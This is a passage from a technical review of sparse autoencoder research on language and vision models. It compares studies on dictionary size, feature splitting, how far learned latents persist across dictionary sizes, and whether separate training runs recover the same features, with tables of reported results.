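| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

All four recovered more at k = 100 than at k = 20. Since about 34 factors are active on average, this fits the finding that too low a k does more damage than too high. The differences between types are harder to explain. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to a whole batch, and *Sparse but Wrong* predicts that results for one will hold for the other. Matryoshka SAEs come last here but had the best matches in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. The two studies score matches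 differently and may have trained the SAEs differently, so neither ranking is reliable. But if such details can change recovery this much, failing to find the factors is weak evidence about whether the dictionary had the right number of vectors.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, varied the penalty, the dictionary size and the nesting of one feature within another to find where correct recovery gives way to merging. In 200 training runs, neither outcome occurred. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between true and learned vectors was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. In a case with two nested features, the optimal solution is known to merge them, so Plascencia suggests that trained SAEs may not reach the solutions that theory describes. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned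 combinations of settings, and the penalty may have been too weak in all ten, since so many latents were active.

The SAE's simple encoder may be part of the problem. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which also uses artificial data in 768 dimensions, reports that recalculating the weights for each input while keeping the dictionary fixed brings them closer to the true weights. A latent can therefore fire on the wrong inputs even when its vector is right. Shi and colleagues note that, on the SynthSAEBench generator, the k that gives the best vectors isn't the one that gives the most accurate firing.

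### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails when every feature has a fixed direction and the activation is exactly their sum is unlikely to work on a real network. By this reasoning, failures are more informative than successes. The reasoning is mostly sound, but it assumes that artificial data are easier in every respect, which may not be true. A trained network can arrange its features to reduce interference between those that occur together, whereas most generators choose directions at random. Features in artificial data can also be unusually crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in their benchmark is similar to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

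The successes depend heavily on the factors being independent. Sulam and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues and *Beyond SAEs* all used factors that occur independently or nearly so, and the experiments on hedging and on k show that mixing largely disappears when factors are independent. In language, almost every feature is correlated with others, so there is less reason to expect a slightly wrong size or sparsity to do little harm. In the small experiments, though, correlation caused no trouble when size and sparsity were both exactly right.

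All these generators assume linearity, so they don't test it. They also give each factor one direction and one strength, so none includes a factor like the teapot's azimuth. The parity networks are an exception because they had to learn their own representation, but the experimenters knew only a limit on the number of features, not the features' directions.

The generators also have a finite list of factors. SynthSAEBench has 16,384, and even the rarest occur often enough that 200 million samples give an SAE many examples of each. If a language model's list has no obvious end, no dictionary size can exactly match the number of factors, and every real dictionary is undersized, which is the case where hedging occurs.

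Experiments with random directions also can't show whether people could interpret a correct dictionary. The generator's factors have no meaning, so recovering them perfectly is evidence only that the dictionary's vectors match the factors.

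## Dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against, so researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and compare them. If the network has a finite list of features and training finds them, then above some size every dictionary should contain the same vectors, and any extra latents should stay dead.

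### Split latents and new ones

Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a small dictionary for their one-layer language model had a single latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. Leask and colleagues recount that three latents replaced it in a larger dictionary, one responding to letters in such strings, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. When several narrower latents replace a broad one like this, it is called feature splitting. It fits the conjecture that a small dictionary covers the same features as a large one, only less specifically.

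A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and also found splitting. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. But some latents in the larger dictionaries had no broader counterpart in the smaller ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, while none of the nearby latents in the smallest dictionary were related to earthquakes.

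Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often the training text mentioned it. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion words or word fragments needs a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents to have that chance.

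Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect the rule with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, a dictionary ten times larger reaches concepts about ten times rarer, and no size is a natural place to stop.

The largest dictionary was not complete by this standard. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent, even though about 65% of the dictionary's latents were dead. On artificial data, dead latents had been a sign that a dictionary was too large. This result shows that the sign is unreliable when training is imperfect. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

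A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, however. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If the network represents some boroughs this way, a dictionary could be complete without a vector for each borough. The 60% figure measures incompleteness only if every borough should have its own vector, and whether it should is part of the question Smith raised about how to divide concepts.

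### Moving latents between dictionaries

To separate splitting from new information more systematically, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The GPT-2 SAEs all had the same sparsity penalty and used between 35 and 44 latents per input on average. Their reconstruction error fell from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest. The first doubling reduced the error by 18%, and the last still reduced it by 6%.

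In a method called stitching, a researcher copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the error again. The error falls if the smaller SAE lacked the latent's information and rises if it already had it, because the combined SAE then counts that information twice.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by direction. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE, and otherwise called it a reconstruction latent. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4. An earlier post, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents of one GPT-2 SAE to the SAE with 768:

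| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the novel latents reduced the error, and adding all 657 together reduced it by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". The reconstruction latents were less consistent, since about a third of them also reduced the error. Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

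Random differences between training runs can't account for so many novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents were reconstruction latents, versus 57% in this comparison between different sizes.

Reconstruction latents must replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, because adding them would duplicate information. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of vectors above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit. Most swaps reduced the number of active latents but usually increased the error slightly. In some groups, one latent in the smaller SAE was linked to several in the larger one, as expected from splitting. In others, one latent in the larger SAE was linked to several in the smaller one, which suggests it combined them, like "blue square" in the earlier example.

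The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. This alone isn't evidence against a true list of features, since GPT-2's list could contain more than 98,304 features. Evidence that the larger dictionaries combine features would be more damaging, because a dictionary would then lose some correct vectors as it gained others.

### Decomposing the vector for Einstein

To look for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE reconstructs each of these vectors from about four of the 2,304 vectors in its own dictionary. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. It broke down a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones,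 operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

The decompositions are meaningful more often than expected by chance. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the original latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-SAE's vectors also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations, and replacing them with their nearest equivalents from such an SAE made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. The vectors in a large dictionary therefore break down into parts that roughly match the vectors in a small one.

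However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the vectors. If the Einstein vector were the sum of a few general ones, those vectors should reproduce it almost exactly. The unexplained part could be error in the meta-SAE or could include a direction specific to Einstein. In the second case, the large dictionary has learned a new feature but mixed general ones into the same vector. The meta-SAE's partial success is also unsurprising, because a small dictionary can explain part of any clustered set of vectors by using one vector for each cluster.

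Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Their tests support this advice. When they used the single best latent to detect labelled properties, the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight data sets. When they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts were affected, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

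### Vectors that persist

According to the theorems of Peng and colleagues, a growing dictionary should keep the common features it has already found and add rarer ones, if atomic features exist and k is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, with nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. They set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 vectors, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest.

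They counted a vector as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Within each comparison, a vector could be matched to only one other. As a check, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with k = 128 and compared them with the same larger dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | Larger dictionaries to match | Gemini, original k | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron, original k | Nemotron, k = 128 |
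|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the figure of about 70% at size 4,096, which is the highest in the table. Fewer than half the vectors at 32,768 persisted, although they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Much of this shortfall would occur even between dictionaries of the same size. When Peng and colleagues trained the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 vectors twice from different random starting points, only 54.5% of the vectors matched. The number of persistent vectors still grew with dictionary size, from 303 to 2,974 and then 15,881 for Gemini.

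Persistent latents also tended to be more common. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found for chemical elements and cities, using a different kind of model and a different measure.

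Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means, a method that divides the texts into a chosen number of separate groups. With more groups, all of them become smaller. Larger SAEs instead had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. The theory predicts this, but the evidence is weak because part of the contrast follows from how the two methods assign texts. K-means puts each text in only one group, so the average group must shrink as the number of groups grows, whereas an SAE can use many latents for the same text.

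### General latents that disappear and return

Persistence doesn't show what a latent responds to, so Peng and colleagues also used three hierarchies with known labels. These were 200,000 English words, grouped by first letter and then by first two letters; about 69,000 cities, grouped by country and continent; and about 123,000 species, grouped from kingdom down to genus. In each dictionary, they used half the data to choose the latent that best identified each category, then tested that latent on the other half. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most members of the category and on little else.

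At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. If splitting simply replaced general latents with specific ones, the scores for continents and first letters should have fallen as the dictionaries grew. Because the best scores came from the largest sizes tested, the experiments don't show at what size, if any, the scores stop improving. Whether a dictionary recovers a concept also depends on the input. Peng and colleagues had to put each city in the question "what continent is [city] in", because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without such a prompt.

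Words beginning with "a" show how a general latent can be lost. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words that activated a given latent in the Gemini dictionaries.

| Dictionary size | Latent | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
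| 131,072 | "a" | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | "ab" | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 512 vectors, one latent covered nearly all the words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, and the "a" latent missed most words with those prefixes. The vectors of these specific latents had absorbed part of the general "a" direction. The "ab" vector was about 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" vector plus 0.36 times its "a" vector. In the largest dictionary, the two directions were separate, and the "a" latent fired for all the words beginning with "a".

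The temporary loss of the "a" latent resembles the mesoscale feature splitting that Peng and colleagues predicted, but its return is better evidence about k than about dictionary size. The value of k was 32 in the first two dictionaries and 128 in the largest, and raising it in the smaller ones eliminated the loss.

They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for pairs of a general latent (the parent) and a specific one (the child), where the parent fired on at least 70% of the texts that activated the child. They found 114,762 pairs, which formed chains such as food, potatoes, hash browns. A large dictionary can therefore contain general latents alongside specific ones. The 70% threshold doesn't rule out partial absorption, though, since a food latent could miss more than a quarter of the texts that activate the potato latent and still qualify.

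### Why the conclusions differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the direction of comparison. Peng and colleagues counted how many of a smaller dictionary's vectors reappeared in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues counted how many of a larger dictionary's vectors were new. Both proportions can be high. If a dictionary doubles in size and keeps 70% of its old vectors, those make up 35% of the new dictionary, and the rest can be new or altered. The remaining disagreement is about whether enlarging a dictionary always alters some vectors, as Leask and colleagues suggest, or whether the altered vectors disappear with enough vectors and a high enough k.

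Sparsity is the best-supported explanation. The GPT-2 SAEs never used more than 44 latents per input on average, even as the dictionary grew 128-fold, and the "a" latent shows that a tight limit on active latents can produce splitting. Bussmann and Leask built combined dictionaries by collecting only the novel latents from SAEs of increasing size. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, which suggests that many vectors in the large SAE served mainly to keep the number of active latents low. However, the combined dictionaries used far more latents per input (about 110 for one with 10,485 latents, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size), and loosening the ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty would also have reduced its error.

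Raising k restored the "a" latent but lowered persistence in five of the six comparisons in the earlier table, so it is not a complete remedy. In a dictionary of 512, a k of 128 allows a quarter of the latents to be active at once, which is hardly sparse. The choice of k can also change a dictionary about as much as a 32-fold increase in size. When only k changed, from 32 to 128 at size 4,096, 72% of the Gemini vectors had a match, almost the same as the share that persisted through all five larger dictionaries.

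The kind of model may matter too. GPT-2's activations describe one word or word fragment in its context, while an embedding summarises a whole text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. The SAEs also differed. The GPT-2 SAEs used an L1 penalty, which favours combinations more readily than TopK does, and were trained on 300 million samples, compared with at least 2 billion for the embedding SAEs. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

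The matching threshold is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups used 0.7 for their main results. But this threshold may overstate persistence. In the earlier example of pets, with fixed strengths, the single vector for the whole family has a similarity of 0.87 with both "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", which replace it in a larger dictionary. So it counts as persistent, even though no latent in the larger dictionary fires for all pets. With more kinds of pet, all equally common, the similarity falls but stays above 0.7.

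Comparing when latents fire is a better test for this problem. If pets are rare in the data and the pet latent splits into four equal parts, the correlation between the old latent and each new one is only about 0.5. Peng and colleagues also ran this comparison, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. At size 4,096, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted, so splitting probably doesn't explain most of the persistence in direction. However, an even split into two would give a correlation of about 0.71 and could still pass. They also used a stricter rule that rejects any vector with more than one possible match, which would exclude the pet example, but the 70% figure comes from the looser rule.

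A fixed threshold can also be wrong in the other direction, because the similarity at which latents become redundant can differ between models. In Gemma 2, Leask and colleagues found that latents with a similarity above 0.4 were largely redundant, so a threshold of 0.7 would have classed many of them as new.

Together, these experiments support the idea that SAEs repeatedly find a core of common features, and that too low a k causes at least some splitting. They don't show that a dictionary is complete at any size, and the largest one Peng and colleagues trained has no larger one to compare it with.

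### Choosing a size by description length

Without a natural dictionary size, one can look for the size that compresses the model's activations best. *Interpretability as Compression* (Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the SAE that needs the fewest bits to describe the activations to a given accuracy. It argues that maximising sparsity alone favours very wide dictionaries, while minimising bits can avoid splitting features unnecessarily.

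The number of active latents is an incomplete measure of how simply an SAE describes an input. The smallest GPT-2 SAE uses about 35 of its 768 latents per input and the largest about 44 of its 98,304, so by this measure they are almost equally simple. But if all combinations are equally likely, specifying which latents are active takes about 200 bits for the smallest and 550 for the largest. The largest SAE also reconstructs the activations much more accurately, so deciding whether the extra bits are worthwhile requires comparing the SAEs at equal accuracy.

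For coloured shapes of fixed intensity, the principle favours six vectors for the separate colours and shapes, whereas the sparsity penalty favours nine vectors for their combinations. Naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, and naming one of nine combinations takes log₂ 9 bits. Both come to about 3.17 bits, but the six-vector dictionary has a shorter total description because it has fewer vectors to write down.

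Ayonrinde et al. tried the approach on images of handwritten digits. The best dictionary had vectors for substantial line segments, which a person would recognise as parts of a digit. Dictionaries of whole memorised digits or of tiny fragments did worse. This result makes sense because people write digits stroke by stroke, but handwritten digits are a much easier case than a language model.

The dictionary size that gives the shortest description depends on what the description includes. A dictionary with a separate vector for each of 300 million activations needs only about 28 bits to identify the right one, so leaving out the bits needed to store the dictionary would favour memorisation. Higher accuracy can also justify more vectors. Description length can therefore identify a best size for a stated purpose, but that size need not equal the number of features in the network.

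### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Splitting may also result from decomposing activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Weights are the fixed numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. The method expresses each table of weights as a sum of simple components, each reading one direction in its input and writing one direction in its output. Training favours solutions in which few components are necessary for any particular input.

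Another requirement discourages splitting. The network's output must stay roughly the same when training removes the unnecessary components fully or partly, in any combination, including the combinations that do the most damage. If a method replaced two useful components with hundreds of narrow ones, each for a slightly different input, and marked only one as necessary at a time, many of the others would remain switched on during training. Their outputs would add up to something too large and in the wrong direction. SAE training has no such test, because inactive latents contribute nothing.

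Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with four limits on the number of components, the largest eight times the smallest. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 components, with about the same accuracy and sparsity. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. When they increased the transcoders' size from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

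They then counted how many components or latents had more than one match in a larger version, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5. For transcoders with a separate dictionary for each layer, 57.0% of the latents in the smaller version had more than one match in the larger one. For the weight components, the figure was 2.7% when the limit rose eightfold.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weight components generally matched poorly between versions, and a component with no match can't have two. The steady number of components in use doesn't have this weakness, and Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed, despite trying many training settings. This steady number is the closest anyone has come in a language model to the plateau that a finite list of features would produce.

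But a stable number of components doesn't mean that the components themselves are stable. Between runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average similarity between a component's direction and its best match was only about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one. The components are also pieces of the network's computation, which need not correspond one to one with directions in its activations, so a steady count of 7,000 components doesn't imply that an activation dictionary should have 7,000 vectors.

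### How many latents represent a fire

All these comparisons depend on a rule for deciding which latents count, and a study of satellite data shows how much the rule can matter. In *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, Young and Keshav (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that summarise a year of satellite observations for each ten-metre square of land. To find latents for wildfire in the western United States, they compared burned and unburned land in each year. They counted a latent if it was much more active on burned land in the year after the fire, differed little before the fire, and had largely returned to normal by the third year after it.

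With their standard threshold for "much more active", 32 of the 1,024 latents qualified. When they varied the threshold from a quarter of that value to four times it, the number fell from 74 to 4. The group's usefulness hardly changed, with its average activation peaking in the expected year for 88% of the test fires with 74 latents, 89% with 32 and 84% with 4. The embeddings contain information about fire, but the data don't determine how many latents represent it.

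A fixed threshold also makes dictionaries of different sizes hard to compare. As Young and Keshav increased the size, the typical difference between disturbed and undisturbed land fell about 50-fold, so a threshold that was 14 times the typical difference in their smallest dictionary was 660 times the typical difference in their largest. With that threshold, latents for fire would seem to disappear as the dictionary grew, even if the dictionary represented fire just as well. Young and Keshav therefore set the threshold relative to the typical difference in each dictionary.

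## Whether separate training runs find the same features

If a layer's activations allow only one sparse dictionary, and training finds it, every training run should return the same vectors regardless of its random starting values. Researchers can test this on real networks without a list of the true features.

Disagreement between runs isn't always a failure, though, because spare vectors can cause some of it. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained dictionaries of 160 vectors on artificial data with only 80 factors. The factors had an average similarity of 0.95 with their matched vectors, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Several vectors can match the same factor about equally well, and the selection varies from run to run. So only the full hypothesis, which has no spare vectors, requires runs to agree.

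Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a dictionary is correct either, because all the runs can share a bias. Principal component analysis returns the same vectors every time on the same data, yet it separated the teapot's factors poorly. If an L1 penalty favours composition in every run, SAEs could all learn the same wrong dictionary.

The set-up can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think another study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers in that collection probably depended on the shared seed. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that even when a latent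 recurs for reasons other than the set-up, its recurrence doesn't confirm the meaning people have given it.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion words and word fragments in the same order for both SAEs, so only the initial weights differed.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

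The share of latents without a match fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a latent will reappear in another run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

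Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs of the same size learned largely the same features. Paulo and Belrose point out that these earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. In their tests on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. Overlap fell as they increased the dictionary size or k, and rose with longer training.

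The amount of training data affects agreement between SAEs much more than it affects reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in it. With 50 million, 29% did. A reconstruction error that has levelled off therefore doesn't show that the dictionary would stay the same with more data.

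In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents fail to recur. On average, a latent had a counterpart in another run about 75% of the time. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Switching off unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

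Together, the unstable latents' vectors covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided the region differently. Similarly, on artificial data whose true factors lay in a low-dimensional space, the SAEs recovered the space but not the individual factors. If this is what happens in GPT-2, part of the activation space has no preferred set of vectors, and it makes little sense to ask how many it should have. However, by one measure the region has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole layer, compared with 80% for the stable latents. That is large enough that two runs could cover it similarly without having much else in common.

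### What counts as a match

These percentages depend on the rule for matching. Suppose that one run has vectors a₁ to a₄ and another has b₁ to b₄, with these cosine similarities:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The loosest rule checks each vector's nearest neighbour in the other run, so a₁ and a₂ can both match b₁. One-to-one matching gives b₁ to a₁ and leaves a₂ with b₂. An exclusive rule counts a pair only if neither vector has another candidate above the threshold. The share of the first run's vectors that have a match is then:

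| Rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| One-to-one | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Exclusive | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Paulo and Belrose's rule can give an even lower figure than ordinary one-to-one matching, because it also requires the encoder vectors to match. Without a similarity threshold, the encoder and dictionary pairings could agree on features that are not very similar. For example, the encoder vectors might also pair a₄ with b₄, even though the similarity of their dictionary vectors is only 0.40. Ghosh and colleagues make this point more generally.

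The choice between nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods selected nearly identical sets of latents. The choice matters more when a dictionary contains many near-copies.

Some studies report the average similarity after one-to-one matching instead of a percentage. In the example, that average is about 0.68. Like a middling MMCS, it doesn't show how many vectors reappeared. The average for unrelated vectors also depends on the number of dimensions. Song and colleagues ran one test with 16 factors in eight dimensions, where TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true factors and standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. Two unrelated sets of 16 random vectors in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had recovered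 almost nothing.

### Consistency as a goal

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song and colleagues think it is too early to give up on finding dictionaries that agree across runs. If dictionaries change from run to run, researchers have to label the latents again each time, and nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent. They accept that perfect agreement is unlikely, but argue that a decomposition is more useful if it is stable, even if it doesn't list every feature the model uses.

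Song and colleagues' main evidence is an average similarity of 0.80 between the paired latents of separately trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. The most common latents averaged 0.96 and the rarest 0.51. A language model also rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched, on a scale of 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with high similarity and 1.7 for those with the lowest. The 0.80 somewhat overstates typical agreement, because Song and colleagues tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement.

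They also found that TopK SAEs agreed more than standard ones, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Results for vision models conflict as well. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2, Meta's image model, with four different seeds. The average similarity between runs was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In one example, the second most important latent for recognising rabbits in one run had no counterpart with a similarity above 0.58 in another. A 2026 study with a different dictionary size, sparsity and training procedure reached 0.84 with TopK SAEs on the same family of models, so these choices can matter as much as the type of SAE.

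Fel and colleagues' remedy is to restrict where the dictionary vectors can lie. In an archetypal SAE, each vector must be a weighted average of data points, with no negative weights. Averaging over hundreds of millions of points would be impractical, so they first summarise the data with 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where C holds the fixed centres, each row of W holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a small learned correction. (Here the dictionary vectors are the rows of D.) Average similarity on DINOv2 rose to 0.93, while the share of variance explained stayed at 89%, almost the same as for TopK. Two older methods based on matrix factorisation were just as stable but explained only 55% and 67%.

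It is hard to tell how much of this agreement comes from the data. The centres don't change during training, and in the published pseudocode every dictionary vector starts at one of them. Runs that share centres would then start from the same dictionary, which could make them agree even if the data allowed many different dictionaries.

A separate test gives better evidence that the restriction helps find real factors. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, passed them through vision models, and trained dictionaries with exactly one vector per object. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single latent indicated whether it was present. Archetypal SAEs scored about 94% to 96%, and ordinary TopK SAEs about 81% to 83%. With 20 objects, a latent that never fired would score 80%, so the TopK results are weaker than the percentages suggest.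 The TopK SAEs had the right number of vectors but did not reliably give each object its own.

If researchers choose a method because its training runs find the same features, that agreement is weaker evidence that the method has found something in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds while still presenting SAE features as one valid decomposition among possibly many.

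### Conditions for near-uniqueness

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two separately trained SAEs must be nearly identical. They first prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this. If the dictionary fails the spark condition, two encoders could both use it and make the same errors, yet activate different latents. Comparing two SAEs therefore also requires checking whether the same latents fire on each input.

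Their result depends on four conditions:

- The SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.
- The training data sample the activations densely.
- Dictionary vectors that are used together are distinct enough.
- Latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

The third condition is a weaker form of restricted isometry. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the vectors that the SAE uses on any two actual inputs, so they can estimate it from data and encourage it with a penalty during training. The fourth rules out, for example, two latents that always fire together. For each set of latents that fire together, the weights must also spread over a region with some volume. Nelson and colleagues strengthened this requirement after translating the proof into Lean, because the original version was too weak.

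If two SAEs meet these conditions and their error is at most ε on almost every input, their dictionaries and weights match, apart from order and sign, to within a discrepancy that shrinks to zero as ε does. The theorem doesn't explicitly assume that the network has true features, but it does so implicitly as ε goes to zero, because an SAE with no error would itself be an exact sparse description of the activations. The theorem compares only SAEs of the same size and sparsity, so it can't identify the right size.

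The experiments tested three changes to a TopK SAE, added one after another: allowing negative weights, penalising vectors used together for being too similar, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data with 4,096 factors, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999 with all three changes. Part of the gain came from the data, because its weights were negative as often as positive and an ordinary TopK SAE can't produce negative weights.

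Results on real networks were less clear-cut. In the table, "overlap" is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Version | Pythia-160M error | Similarity | Overlap | DINOv2 error | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
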